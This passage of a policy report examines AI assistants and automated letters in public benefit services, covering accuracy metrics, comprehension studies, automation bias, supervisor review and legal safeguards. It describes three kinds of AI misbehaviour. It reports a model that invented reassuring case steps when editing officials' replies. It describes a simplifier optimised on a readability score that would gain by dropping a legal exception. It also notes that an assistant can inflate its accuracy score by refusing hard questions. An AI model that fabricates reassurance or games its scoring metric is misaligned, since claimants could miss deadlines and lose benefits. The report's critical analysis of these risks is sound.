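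The two rates should be reported together, because an assistant can raise its accuracy rate by refusing difficult questions. Suppose it declined another 500 questions, half of which it would have answered accurately. Inaccurate answers would fall from 880 to 630 and accuracy would rise to 92.4%, but accurate answers would also fall, from 7,920 to 7,670. That may be a good trade when an error could cause someone to lose a benefit, but it is a poor one when the question is how to renew a passport.

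The chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer also rises with each question a person asks. People in the app pilot asked about four questions each. If 90% of answers were accurate and errors were independent, someone who asked four questions would have about a 34% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer. But errors probably cluster, so a person with an unusual case might get several while someone with ordinary questions gets none.

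Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the government thinks at most half of those callers could use the assistant instead. If half did, and each asked one question, the same rates would produce 39,600 accurate answers, 4,400 inaccurate ones and 6,000 non-answers every day.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Imagine two assistants in Westmark that both score 90%, each with 880 inaccurate answers out of 8,800. The first gets only office opening hours wrong, so a few hundred people waste a bus fare. The second makes mostly minor mistakes, but 40 of its wrong answers tell new mothers that a raise has ended their family benefit. If the benefit is $300 a month and each woman gives up five months of it, together they lose $60,000.

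An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish between wrongly telling people they qualify and wrongly telling them they don't. Carla, who earns too much, may spend an evening on a failed application if she is told that she qualifies, but Ana could lose the benefit if she is wrongly told that she doesn't.

A good average can also hide poor results on a particular subject. LITRG found that GOV.UK Chat gave a full and useful answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but LITRG's small test suggested that the assistant's accuracy on tax was below 90%. Its overall accuracy could still be 90% if it does better on other subjects. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so a separate score for it would be more useful than a more precise average.

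### Why the three results are not a ranking

The 12-point gap between GOV.UK Chat and Gemini is not a reliable measure of their relative accuracy, because the figures come from different kinds of tests. CitizenQuery-UK tested how well models could answer questions about British guidance from their training alone. CIVI tested whether models could find the rules of three other countries by searching the open web, and gave no partial credit. The GOV.UK pilots tested a complete service that had its own collection of pages and could decline to answer.

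The app pilot used Claude Sonnet 4, according to DSIT. A later version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 63% on CIVI. If the government's 90% came from the pilot, the older model scored higher because it had an easier search, different questions and different assessors, not because it knew more about public services.

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat outscores widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. That is plausible, because GOV.UK Chat can't draw on American websites or old forum posts. But the team has not published the other assistants' scores, and DSIT said in 2025 that the test questions were not public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Full Fact argues that AI companies should not assess their own products, and the same applies to a government that wants people to use its chatbot instead of the telephone.

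The restricted collection can also be a disadvantage for the official tool. LITRG points out that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance but not HMRC's manuals, which explain tax rules in more detail. A general assistant might find an exception that appears only in a manual, but GOV.UK Chat could not. An assessor who compared GOV.UK Chat's answer with the general guidance might still mark it as accurate.

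## Studies of readers: understanding, trust and warnings

GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy rate doesn't measure whether people understand its answers. Ana could read a letter that states the pregnancy exception correctly and still think it covers only women who are pregnant now. Researchers can find misreadings like this only by testing readers.

### Plainer letters

The Behavioral Insights Team's *Helping governments communicate more effectively* (2024) describes a test of the letter that tells people in Nevada whether they qualify for unemployment benefit. The team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, recruited 2,009 people online who resembled Nevada's claimants. It randomly assigned each person the original letter or one of three plainer versions, then asked them about its contents.

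The version that only simplified the wording raised comprehension the most, by nearly five percentage points. Versions that also had a clearer layout, with or without a friendly tone, did no better. The team also asked 16 people in Las Vegas to think aloud as they looked at two of the new letters. These readers liked short headings and bullet points, though that shows only what they preferred.

The consultancy suggested that the gain might mean 12,500 fewer phone calls a year, or 5% of the roughly 250,000 calls Nevada's unemployment line received in 2022. This is a guess, because the test didn't measure calls. A better letter might also prompt some calls. If Ben's letter showed that Westmark had counted $2,500 of income instead of $2,050, he would have a good reason to phone.

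Layout can also change what people do. New York City's old summons for minor offences put the court date near the bottom, below details such as the person's height and hair colour. The warning that missing court would lead to an arrest warrant was on the back. In 2016 the city moved the date to the top and the warning to the front.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, compared the last people to get the old summons form from each police officer with the first to get the new one from the same officer. The share who missed court was 47% with the old form and 6.2 percentage points lower with the new one. In a second, randomised test, text reminders cut the share who missed court from 37.9% to 29.9%. Reminders that mentioned the warrant for missing court worked better than those that only helped people plan the trip.

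Officers issued the summonses from paper pads, so they were not automated notices. But the result supports moving Ana's exception from "Other Information" on page four to the first page. It is weaker evidence about whether she would understand the exception once she saw it, because a court date is much easier to understand.

A letter can be written plainly without being informal. *The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) reports three American field experiments, with 65,172 recipients in all, in which formal letters got more people to act than informal ones. In one, a city asked 10,000 businesses to register as locally owned or as owned by women or minorities. The informal letter was half as long and easier to read, with a red box and exclamation marks. About 7.3% of its recipients registered, compared with 9.2% of those who got the formal letter. More than 84% of the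 351 researchers and practitioners surveyed had expected the informal letter to do better.

In an online follow-up with 1,189 people, comprehension was almost the same for formal letters (95.2%) and informal ones (93.7%). But people were 21 points more likely to believe that a formal letter came from the government, and found it more credible. That helps when the letter is correct, but an official look would presumably also make Ben's letter, with its wrong income figure, more credible.

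Whether readers act on a message is also an imperfect measure of its success. In another of the experiments, two letters about a California tax credit had identical wording, but the formal-looking one led more people to visit a website (3.6% against 2.8%). It did not lead more people to claim the credit.

### Simplification by language models

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, is the largest reader test of AI simplification. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified versions.

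For the five legal texts, which included housing documents and contracts, the gain was 3.5 points. The paper calls this significant, but it could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error for the medical texts was about six points either way and roughly as many people read the legal ones.

Even with simplified texts, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Each question had five options, so they would have scored about 20% by guessing. The researchers suspect that some of the paid participants hurried, which would lower the scores for both versions.

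The evidence that readers' confidence rose was stronger than the evidence that their understanding did. Confidence rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and it also rose clearly for the legal texts. This added confidence could do harm if the simplified text is wrong or incomplete, because a reader who feels sure of the rule has less reason to phone and ask about it.

Guidroz and colleagues tried to stop the simplifier from dropping or changing information. One model rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10, and another checked for errors, which lowered the score. An invented falsehood took off 0.4 points and a missing claim 0.2. A third model then revised the simplifier's instructions over 824 rounds to raise its average score.

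Suppose a rewrite of Westmark's rule drops the pregnancy exception and its readability score rises from 6 to 7. The rewrite gains 1 point for readability and loses 0.2 for the omission, so instructions that regularly produced such rewrites would score higher than instructions that kept the exception.

It is unclear how often the software dropped a condition. Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or a change in meaning. They had written the questions without seeing the simplified versions, which made the test fair. But each text had only two questions, so a missing exception would have shown up only if one of them asked about it.

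Medical texts gained far more, at 14.6 points. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* also reports a large gain, with correct answers rising from 62.2% to 82.2% when people read medical reports simplified by ChatGPT. Simplification may suit medicine better than law. A model can explain "fibrosis" as scarring without losing meaning, but a legal sentence is often hard because it contains several conditions, all of which the reader needs.

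Automated readability scores can't detect the loss. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of cookie notices, describes a banner that got a perfect comprehensibility score of 100. The banner said that the site used cookies, that continuing to browse meant agreeing to them, and that there was a privacy policy, but it explained almost nothing about what the site did with personal data. The message "Your family benefit will end" would probably score well too.

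Google's test used Gemini versions that are several generations old, and current models may simplify text more faithfully. There seems to be no comparable test on benefit letters, although a project with New Mexico and Oregon will use AI to write food-aid notices, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public Policy Lab with States of New Mexico and Oregon*.

### Satisfying replies and correct ones

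People can like a reply that is wrong. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) took 20 real exchanges from a Chinese website where people write to local leaders. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, edit the officials' replies to make them clearer, more polite and more empathetic. Each of 220 citizens then rated three edited and three original replies, without knowing that AI had edited any of them.

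The edited replies scored higher on every measure. On a five-point scale, the gains were:

| Rating | Gain from AI editing |
|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with the content | 0.28 |
| Trust in government | 0.27 |
| Empathy | 0.27 |
| Feeling heard | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 0.11 |

Satisfaction with the content rose more than twice as much as clarity. Politeness may explain this, but so may the model's instructions to reassure people, where appropriate, by outlining the steps the office was taking or setting clear expectations. If the original reply contained no such steps, the model would have had to invent some. Zhang and Nie did not test whether the edited replies were still correct.

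Suppose a Westmark official writes to Ana, "We have received your letter about your benefit." The model rewrites this as "We understand how worrying this must be. We are reviewing your case and will contact you within ten days." Ana would surely prefer the second version. But if nobody is reviewing her case, she might wait for an answer that never comes and miss the deadline to appeal.

In a British experiment, the Behavioral Insights Team asked just over 5,000 adults to use government web pages to answer questions about a rent dispute and a constipated child. Some had only the pages, and the others also had a chatbot that used a language model. People with the chatbot said the task was easier, but they were slightly less accurate and took longer.

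The team reviewed the conversations and found no inaccurate information from the chatbot, so it may just have distracted people. The pages were short, only about 40% of those offered the chatbot used it, and the experiment dates from about the start of 2024. A better model might help more with a harder task. Although the chatbot had not improved people's answers, access to it seems to have increased their support for government use of AI to help citizens, which was 75% among those with the chatbot and 63% among those without it.

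GOV.UK Chat's own surveys also suggest, though only weakly, that an agency tracking satisfaction alone could miss an improvement in accuracy. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports that in an early trial, to which the government invited 1,000 people, 70% found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied. In the later app pilot, after years of work had improved accuracy, the figures were 73% and 64%. The second survey had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

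### What people do with a warning

Government Digital Service's *How users feel about webchat* (2016) reported that people using British government webchat sometimes doubted that they were talking to a human, and said they would not trust a robot to answer accurately. In GOV.UK Chat's first trial, by contrast, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

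The designers of GOV.UK Chat first put a short warning on the start page, then tried a separate page headed "before you start", but neither worked well enough. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought it couldn't be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK, or thought they would be able to spot any mistake.

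The team then switched to a series of timed messages inside the chat, which explained that AI can state false information confidently. Users had to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the answers could contain errors. This was a much higher share than before, although earlier tests had asked the question slightly differently. More than one in five participants still did not understand, even after designers had spent months improving the warning.

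Ana might understand the warning and accept that chatbots make mistakes, but still believe this particular answer because nothing in it looks wrong to her. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence she should check.

Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes the app's new, shorter introduction, which has three screens. One reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. The team gives no new figure for how many people understand this version. Users also told the team that the tool felt more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot. That may be praise, but it fits poorly with the aim of keeping expectations modest.

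In testing, people followed links to sources when they wanted more detail or reassurance, as the designers had hoped. But people also took the links themselves as a sign of credibility, so links may raise trust even among those who never open them. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a link to the page with the correct rule on bereavement fares, and he still acted on the chatbot's wrong answer.

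Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested source and confidence labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong, including a drug answer that gave a starting dose five times too high.

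People could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63.

The confidence labels did little to help. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, "high confidence" answers scored 3.77 and "low confidence" answers 3.62. The label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Labels could still be useful if the system could reliably detect its own errors, but a false "high confidence" label would make a bad answer more believable. When the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust in those answers dropped by about 1.4 points. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about a benefit may learn that it was wrong only after losing money.

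Interviews with eight AI users suggest that people can also misinterpret confidence labels. Some took "85%" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean how much of the answer came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

The experiment used screenshots, so participants couldn't follow links, which makes it a poor test of whether sources help people who open them. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how often people check.

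There is less evidence on labels that only disclose that a machine wrote the text. One of the British chatbots opened with a message about how it worked and the limits of AI advice, but the Behavioral Insights Team did not report separate results for it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government projects. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy mattered more. In a Japanese experiment from 2020, people trusted public-sector chatbots more for simple, structured services.

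Neither result shows whether a label would lead Ana to check an answer. None of these experiments tested a warning about a specific gap, such as "This answer may not apply if you were pregnant in the past 12 months," which would at least tell her what to look up.

### Online volunteers and people losing a benefit

Most of these readers had nothing at stake. A volunteer who misreads a letter from Nevada only gets a quiz question wrong, but Kimber Taylor and her newborn son lost their health coverage.

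The samples also leave out many of the people who find official letters hardest. Google's study excluded anyone who did not use English as a primary language. In the Chinese study, 88% of the citizens had a degree and none was over 65. Nevada's sample most closely matches the people who would get the letter, but participants who resemble claimants are not waiting for the money themselves.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Someone who is about to lose a benefit has good reason to read the letter carefully, and can ask for help. Propel's *Using AI for SNAP notices*, from a company that makes an app for people on food aid, reports that recipients post their notices on Reddit and Facebook to ask strangers what they mean. But someone in that position may also be frightened, short of time and struggling with English.

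The comparisons between letters are probably more reliable than the scores, because any paid volunteers who hurry would hurry through both versions. Nevada's five-point gain is therefore decent evidence that simpler wording helps, but Google's 48% is a poor guide to how much of a lease a worried tenant would understand.

Readers in field experiments have a real stake in the message. The people in New York did face arrest, and *Why are Benefits Left on the Table?* describes tax-credit mailings that led people to claim about $4 million of $26 million in unclaimed benefits. But these studies count only actions, so they can't distinguish people who did nothing because they misunderstood a letter from people who did nothing because they correctly saw that they didn't qualify.

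Researchers can run such experiments with people who could soon lose their benefits. In *Navigating Medicaid*, Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025) tested ways of informing people whose Medicaid was soon due for renewal. Recipients got the outreach an average of 28 days before their deadline, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Outreach and Assistance from Navigators on Medicaid Renewals*.

A similar study of termination letters could measure how many wrong decisions people get reversed. An agency could introduce a new template office by office, as New York's police did pad by pad, and compare successful appeals along the way, without withholding better letters from anyone for long.

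## Safeguards before and after a message is sent

Testing a new template on real recipients takes months, and an agency has letters to send in the meantime. It can check them for wrong facts, unclear wording and missing legal content before they go out. After sending them, it can make mistakes easier to prove, report and reverse.

### Human review and automation bias

An official can approve every message, watch the system and step in when something looks odd, or set its goals and review the overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these officials as in, on and over the loop, respectively. All three arrangements depend on someone noticing mistakes, and people who check a machine's work often miss them.

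One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a Westmark official can approve a letter with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, more wrong letters will probably be sent.

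In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid program. A control group of 31 answered unaided and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

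Good suggestions helped a lot. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate answered 76% of questions correctly. But on easy questions, which at least 75% of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four questions in that comparison were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as their opinion of their chatbot was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (0.04).

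The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. Those with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate got 73% right, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. An official who reviews fairly good drafts could therefore make them worse on average. A specialist supervisor might do better, because these caseworkers cover a dozen or more programs and 37% of them failed an attention check.

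*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to that guess. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Much of the stronger evidence of bias came from online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

What the reviewer sees also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI tool. When the tool showed the evidence it had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on items it had judged wrongly. Westmark could similarly show an official the pay slip and ask what Ben's monthly income is before showing the $2,500 in the draft letter.

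### Every letter or a sample?

Suppose Westmark sends 10,000 benefit letters a month and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours, or the full-time work of 11 people. Checking a random sample of 200 would take about 33 hours.

If 5% of the letters are wrong, the sample would catch at most about ten of the 500 bad letters, and the rest would go out. But it would almost certainly reveal that there was a problem, and if a faulty template caused it, one repair would fix hundreds of letters. A sample of that size would have about an 82% chance of missing a fault that affects one letter in 1,000. Sampling therefore suits faults that many letters share. When a mistake affects only one person, such as Ben's mistyped income, and could make that person lose a benefit, someone has to check each letter.

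US agencies already use both methods. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2022) has guidance on when and how to review quality and how to correct the problems found. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) notes that when the same employee decides eligibility and arranges the payment, as in some federal benefit programs, agencies tend to have a second employee review and finalise the payment. That check covers awards, but Ana needs someone to check a termination.

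An agency can also select the cases most likely to be wrong for review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways of doing this for food aid. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff check the riskiest ones for mistakes. In the other, a language model reads the documents in every file and flags discrepancies, such as a pay slip that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

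Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be right, that staff would need five minutes for each flag, and that they would fix 80% of the real errors. Under these assumptions, an hour's work corrects nearly eight errors. An unaided check of one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of fixing any error there. If one part in five contained an error, an hour of these checks would fix 0.6 errors. The AI approach stayed cheaper under a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find these errors in real files is largely unproven.

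The flags would probably catch Ben's mistyped income, but they can't catch a fact that has left no trace in the file. If Ana never told Westmark about her pregnancy, the software would have nothing to compare, so somebody would have to ask her.

### Caddy and the supervisor's approval

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, uses an assistant called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. The British government's AI unit, i.AI, developed it with the network's branches around Stockport and Oldham. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it worked in the pilot:

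1. An adviser types a question that has come up with a client.
2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor edits the draft if necessary and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client in suitable words.

The client always deals with a person. Before Caddy, trainees asked supervisors directly, and clients waited while supervisors worked through the queue.

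i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised trial. According to its summary, *Caddy*, supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, and an approved answer took about four minutes. Stanford Law School puts the earlier time at ten minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

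The speed is impressive, but these results don't show how well the supervisors caught mistakes. Suppose they approve 800 of 1,000 drafts and reject 200, all 200 of which are flawed. If the batch contained 210 flawed drafts, they approved ten of them. If it contained 300, they approved 100, so one in eight approved answers was wrong. The advisers' confidence doesn't show how many errors were missed either, because they would also be confident in a wrong answer that a supervisor had approved. To find out, a second expert could recheck a sample of approved answers, or the team could plant drafts with known errors and count how many the supervisors reject.

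Citizens Advice originally required a supervisor to review every response from Caddy. During the pilot, supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. The team began to explore that option and also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and that clients might eventually use directly. By September 2026, Caddy was in over 40 offices, with more than 70 others waiting, and i.AI's *Building better frontline services* described it as sending responses for human checks "when needed".

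A bank of approved answers is a reasonable way to save supervisors' time, but the trial tested a stricter safeguard. The software could also still pick the wrong answer for Ana, which is the main weakness of scripted assistants.

Review works best when the reviewer knows the person. Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, used AI to draft letters confirming what an adviser had told a client. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that, of more than 500 letters, over 45% needed no changes and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who took part in the conversation could notice if a letter left out something important.

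### Plain-language laws and reading scores

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents people need to get a benefit, file taxes or comply with a federal requirement. It covers letters, forms and notices but not regulations. People can't sue to enforce it, and it doesn't bind state agencies such as Florida's. Blank and Osofsky, in The Regulatory Review, cite the Act as one reason agencies adopted automated guidance.

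ISO 24495-1, a voluntary international plain-language standard published in 2023, says readers should be able to get what they need, find it easily, understand it and use it. Ana's letter could be easy to understand and still fail the first criterion if it left out the pregnancy exception, which is the information she needs.

Software can't easily measure whether a letter gives readers what they need, so agencies often measure sentence and word length instead. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which researchers developed for the US Navy in the 1970s, converts them into an American school grade:

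Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "You earn too much to get this aid" is false for Ana, but it scores as very easy to read. It has eight words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.12 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −0.7. Supposedly, a child who hasn't started school could follow it.

The accurate version is "You earn too much to get this aid unless you were pregnant in the past 12 months." It has 17 words and 19 syllables, which gives a grade of about 4.2. Both sentences would pass a limit of, say, grade six. But if Westmark told a language model to make the score as low as possible, the exception would be one of the first things it cut. Setting a maximum score is useful for catching dreadful prose, but trying to minimise the score is harmful.

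Simpler wording helps readers a little, but language models don't always write simply enough without help. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles whose answers were easier to read than the official manuals but still at a 10th- to 12th-grade level. Staff also tended to use it less over time unless managers kept encouraging them.

### A checklist for a benefit letter

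A clear letter can still lack something the law requires, so an agency can check six items before sending it. Software can compare much of the letter with the case record, but some questions need a lawyer or trained official.

| Item | What software can check | What needs legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The outcome matches the one in the case system | Whether readers will recognise it as a decision |
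| Person affected | Each name matches the record, and no one has two conflicting results | Whose income and needs count |
| Facts and figures | The amounts match the record and the employer's data | Whether that income counts, and which exceptions to mention |
| Rule | The cited rule exists and was in force on that date | Whether it supports this decision and the summary is fair |
| Date | The benefit ends after the letter's date, and the deadline is 30 days away | When the appeal period legally begins |
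| Appeal route | The address, phone number and link work | Whether the description of the appeal is accurate |

Ben's letter shows why the source of a figure matters. If the software compares the letter only with the case record, it finds $2,500 in both and approves the letter. If it also checks his employer's report, it finds $2,050 there and can hold the letter. Even when two sources agree, both may repeat the same mistake.

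Legal review need not be expensive, because a lawyer can approve the text for each reason code once instead of reading every letter. Florida has 86 codes for telling people they are ineligible for Medicaid. At two hours per code, reviewing them all would take one lawyer about a month. The lawyer should also read some finished letters, because sentences that are correct on their own can contradict each other when software combines them.

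Nobody seems to have tested this checklist in a trial, but the letters in the Florida case would have failed its checks on the person affected, the facts and figures, and the appeal route. A letter can also pass all six checks and still put the most useful information on page eight, so someone still has to review the layout.

Most of the checking of a generative assistant has to happen before launch. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* advises councils to ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, and to ask questions that their website can't answer. New York's chatbot said that cheese bitten by a rat could be served, an error that a health inspector might have found by asking it a few questions. The article also questions whether a chatbot is useful if people must confirm its answers with an employee. It may not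 be useful for questions about benefit deadlines, but it can still help people find the right form, where mistakes do little harm and users can usually spot them.

### Records that people can keep

After an agency sends a message, the recipient needs to be able to prove what it contained. This is easy with a letter but harder with a chatbot, whose answer may be different an hour later. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies let users obtain a written record of the exchange that shows the date and time.

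A useful record would contain the full question and answer, the official pages the answer drew on as they stood that day, and the software version. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells Ana on 4 May that the pregnancy exception lasts six months. The record would let her prove what she read, and let Westmark find out whether the mistake came from an old web page or from the model.

Most people won't think to save an answer that seems right. An agency could email the record automatically to anyone who is logged in, though a person asking about a sensitive matter may not want a copy in a shared inbox. The record has no legal effect of its own. The rules about reliance determine whether it excuses a missed deadline or a penalty. ACUS only asks agencies to consider protecting people who relied on an answer in good faith, and to announce their position on this prominently.

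The agency's own records may have gaps. Guidance from August 2026 sets out what US agencies must keep, as reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). It doesn't cover AI that employees use for "personal convenience", according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). An official's final letter to Ana would presumably still count as a record. But if the agency treats the AI drafting as personal convenience and discards the model's draft, nobody can later tell whether the model or the official left out the exception.

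### Correcting a message that has already gone out

Correcting a template or web page doesn't help people who have already acted on the old version. ACUS recommends that agencies correct errors promptly, display the date of the last update and keep a searchable public archive that explains each change. It also recommends that they publish all the questions and answers in a scripted assistant. When Blank and Osofsky did their study, no federal agency published an archive of changes.

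An archive would help a lawyer or journalist more than Ana, who has no reason to look up an answer she believes. She needs a message like this: "On 4 May we told you that the pregnancy exception lasts six months. It lasts 12. If you did not claim because of our answer, claim by 30 June and we will treat your claim as made on 4 May." The last sentence matters most, because a correction that arrives after the deadline is of little use unless it also gives people more time to claim.

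Agencies can send corrections on a large scale, as Florida had to do under the court's injunction, but they need to know who received the error. That is simple for letters, except when people have moved, but much harder for a chatbot that doesn't link conversations to names. Keeping those links would create a record of people's questions about debt, illness or immigration. A fair compromise would be to let users choose to be told if an answer they received turns out to be wrong.

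### Reaching a person

ACUS also recommends that automated tools connect users with a human when the tool can't answer a question or the user is having difficulty. This can help someone with an unusual case, because a human can ask about circumstances the software didn't cover. It won't help people who believe a wrong answer, since they don't know that they need help. Agencies should therefore offer human contact beside every answer about losing a benefit, not only when the chatbot can't answer.

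A phone number helps little if nobody answers it, and most Florida callers who wanted an agent did not reach one. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) treats access to food aid as a queueing problem and notes that AI could shorten each call or let some people serve themselves.

When an office is nearly at capacity, a small change in the number of calls can greatly change how long people wait. In a simple queueing model, an office that can handle 100 calls an hour and receives 95 keeps callers waiting about 11 minutes on average. If it receives 80, the average wait falls to under two and a half minutes. A chatbot that correctly answers 15 easy questions an hour could therefore shorten Ana's wait even if she never uses it, but not if its answers confuse people and they phone anyway.

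The person who answers must also be able to see and correct the case record, because an agent who can only read the letter back to Ben can't help him any more than the letter did.

### Learning from complaints and appeals

An agency can find bad letters by recording each appeal with the template or reason code behind it. Suppose Westmark sends 5,000 letters with code 12 and 5,000 with code 40. Code 12 leads to 200 appeals, of which 20 succeed, and code 40 leads to 20, of which 15 succeed. The success rates of 10% and 75% suggest that code 40 is the bigger problem, even though it leads to fewer appeals. Its letter may be so vague that only people with a lawyer realise they have a case.

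Westmark should also review a random sample of cases that nobody appealed. ACUS recommends giving users a way to report errors in automated guidance, which costs little. But most reports will come from people who already know the right answer, and reports help only if an employee reads them. The IRS asked users of its chatbot for feedback, but nobody collected it.

### Four sets of rules

Governments have turned some of these safeguards into rules, with very different legal force.

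| Rules | Legal force | What they cover | Main safeguards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACUS recommendations, 2022 | Advice | Automated guidance from US federal agencies | Dated records, human contact, published corrections | Still advice |
| OMB memo, 2025 | Binds federal agencies but gives the public no rights | "High-impact" AI | Testing, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | In force; compliance deadline passed in April |
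| Finland's 2023 legislation | Statute | Public authorities' chatbots and automated decisions | Disclosure, human contact, human review of decisions | In force since May 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Regulation backed by fines | AI that deals directly with people, and some published content | Disclosure that AI is involved | Applies since August 2026 |

The ACUS list fits automated guidance best and covers both scripted and generative assistants, but agencies don't have to follow it.

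*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they can't reduce its risks properly. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition of high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess their impact and monitor them for harm. The National Law Review also lists human oversight and remedies or appeals for affected people as requirements.

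A program that ends Ana's benefit would fit that definition if a federal agency ran it. A chatbot that misinforms her probably wouldn't, because she makes the decision not to claim. The memo presumes that some uses connected with applications for federal services are high-impact, so America.gov may fall under that presumption once people can apply for benefits there.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance sections for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The State Department's entries for its two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The Department of Health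 and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, had not posted an updated list.

The definition also gives agencies an easy way to avoid the safeguards. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports on hiring advice that the federal personnel office gave in August. The office thinks an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision and still be exempt from the safeguards. Automation bias strengthens his objection. An agency could avoid testing a drafting tool by promising human review, even though testing is how it would find out whether reviewers notice the tool's mistakes.

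Finland's rules give people more protection. An authority that offers advice through a chatbot must tell users they are talking to software and give them a way to reach a human adviser. Under separate provisions, authorities can automate decisions only by following processing rules written in advance, and normally only if the person can ask for a free human review. Authorities therefore can't leave a decision to a language model's discretion. The rules may still be wrong, and if their drafters forgot the pregnancy exception, Ana would still have to ask for the review.

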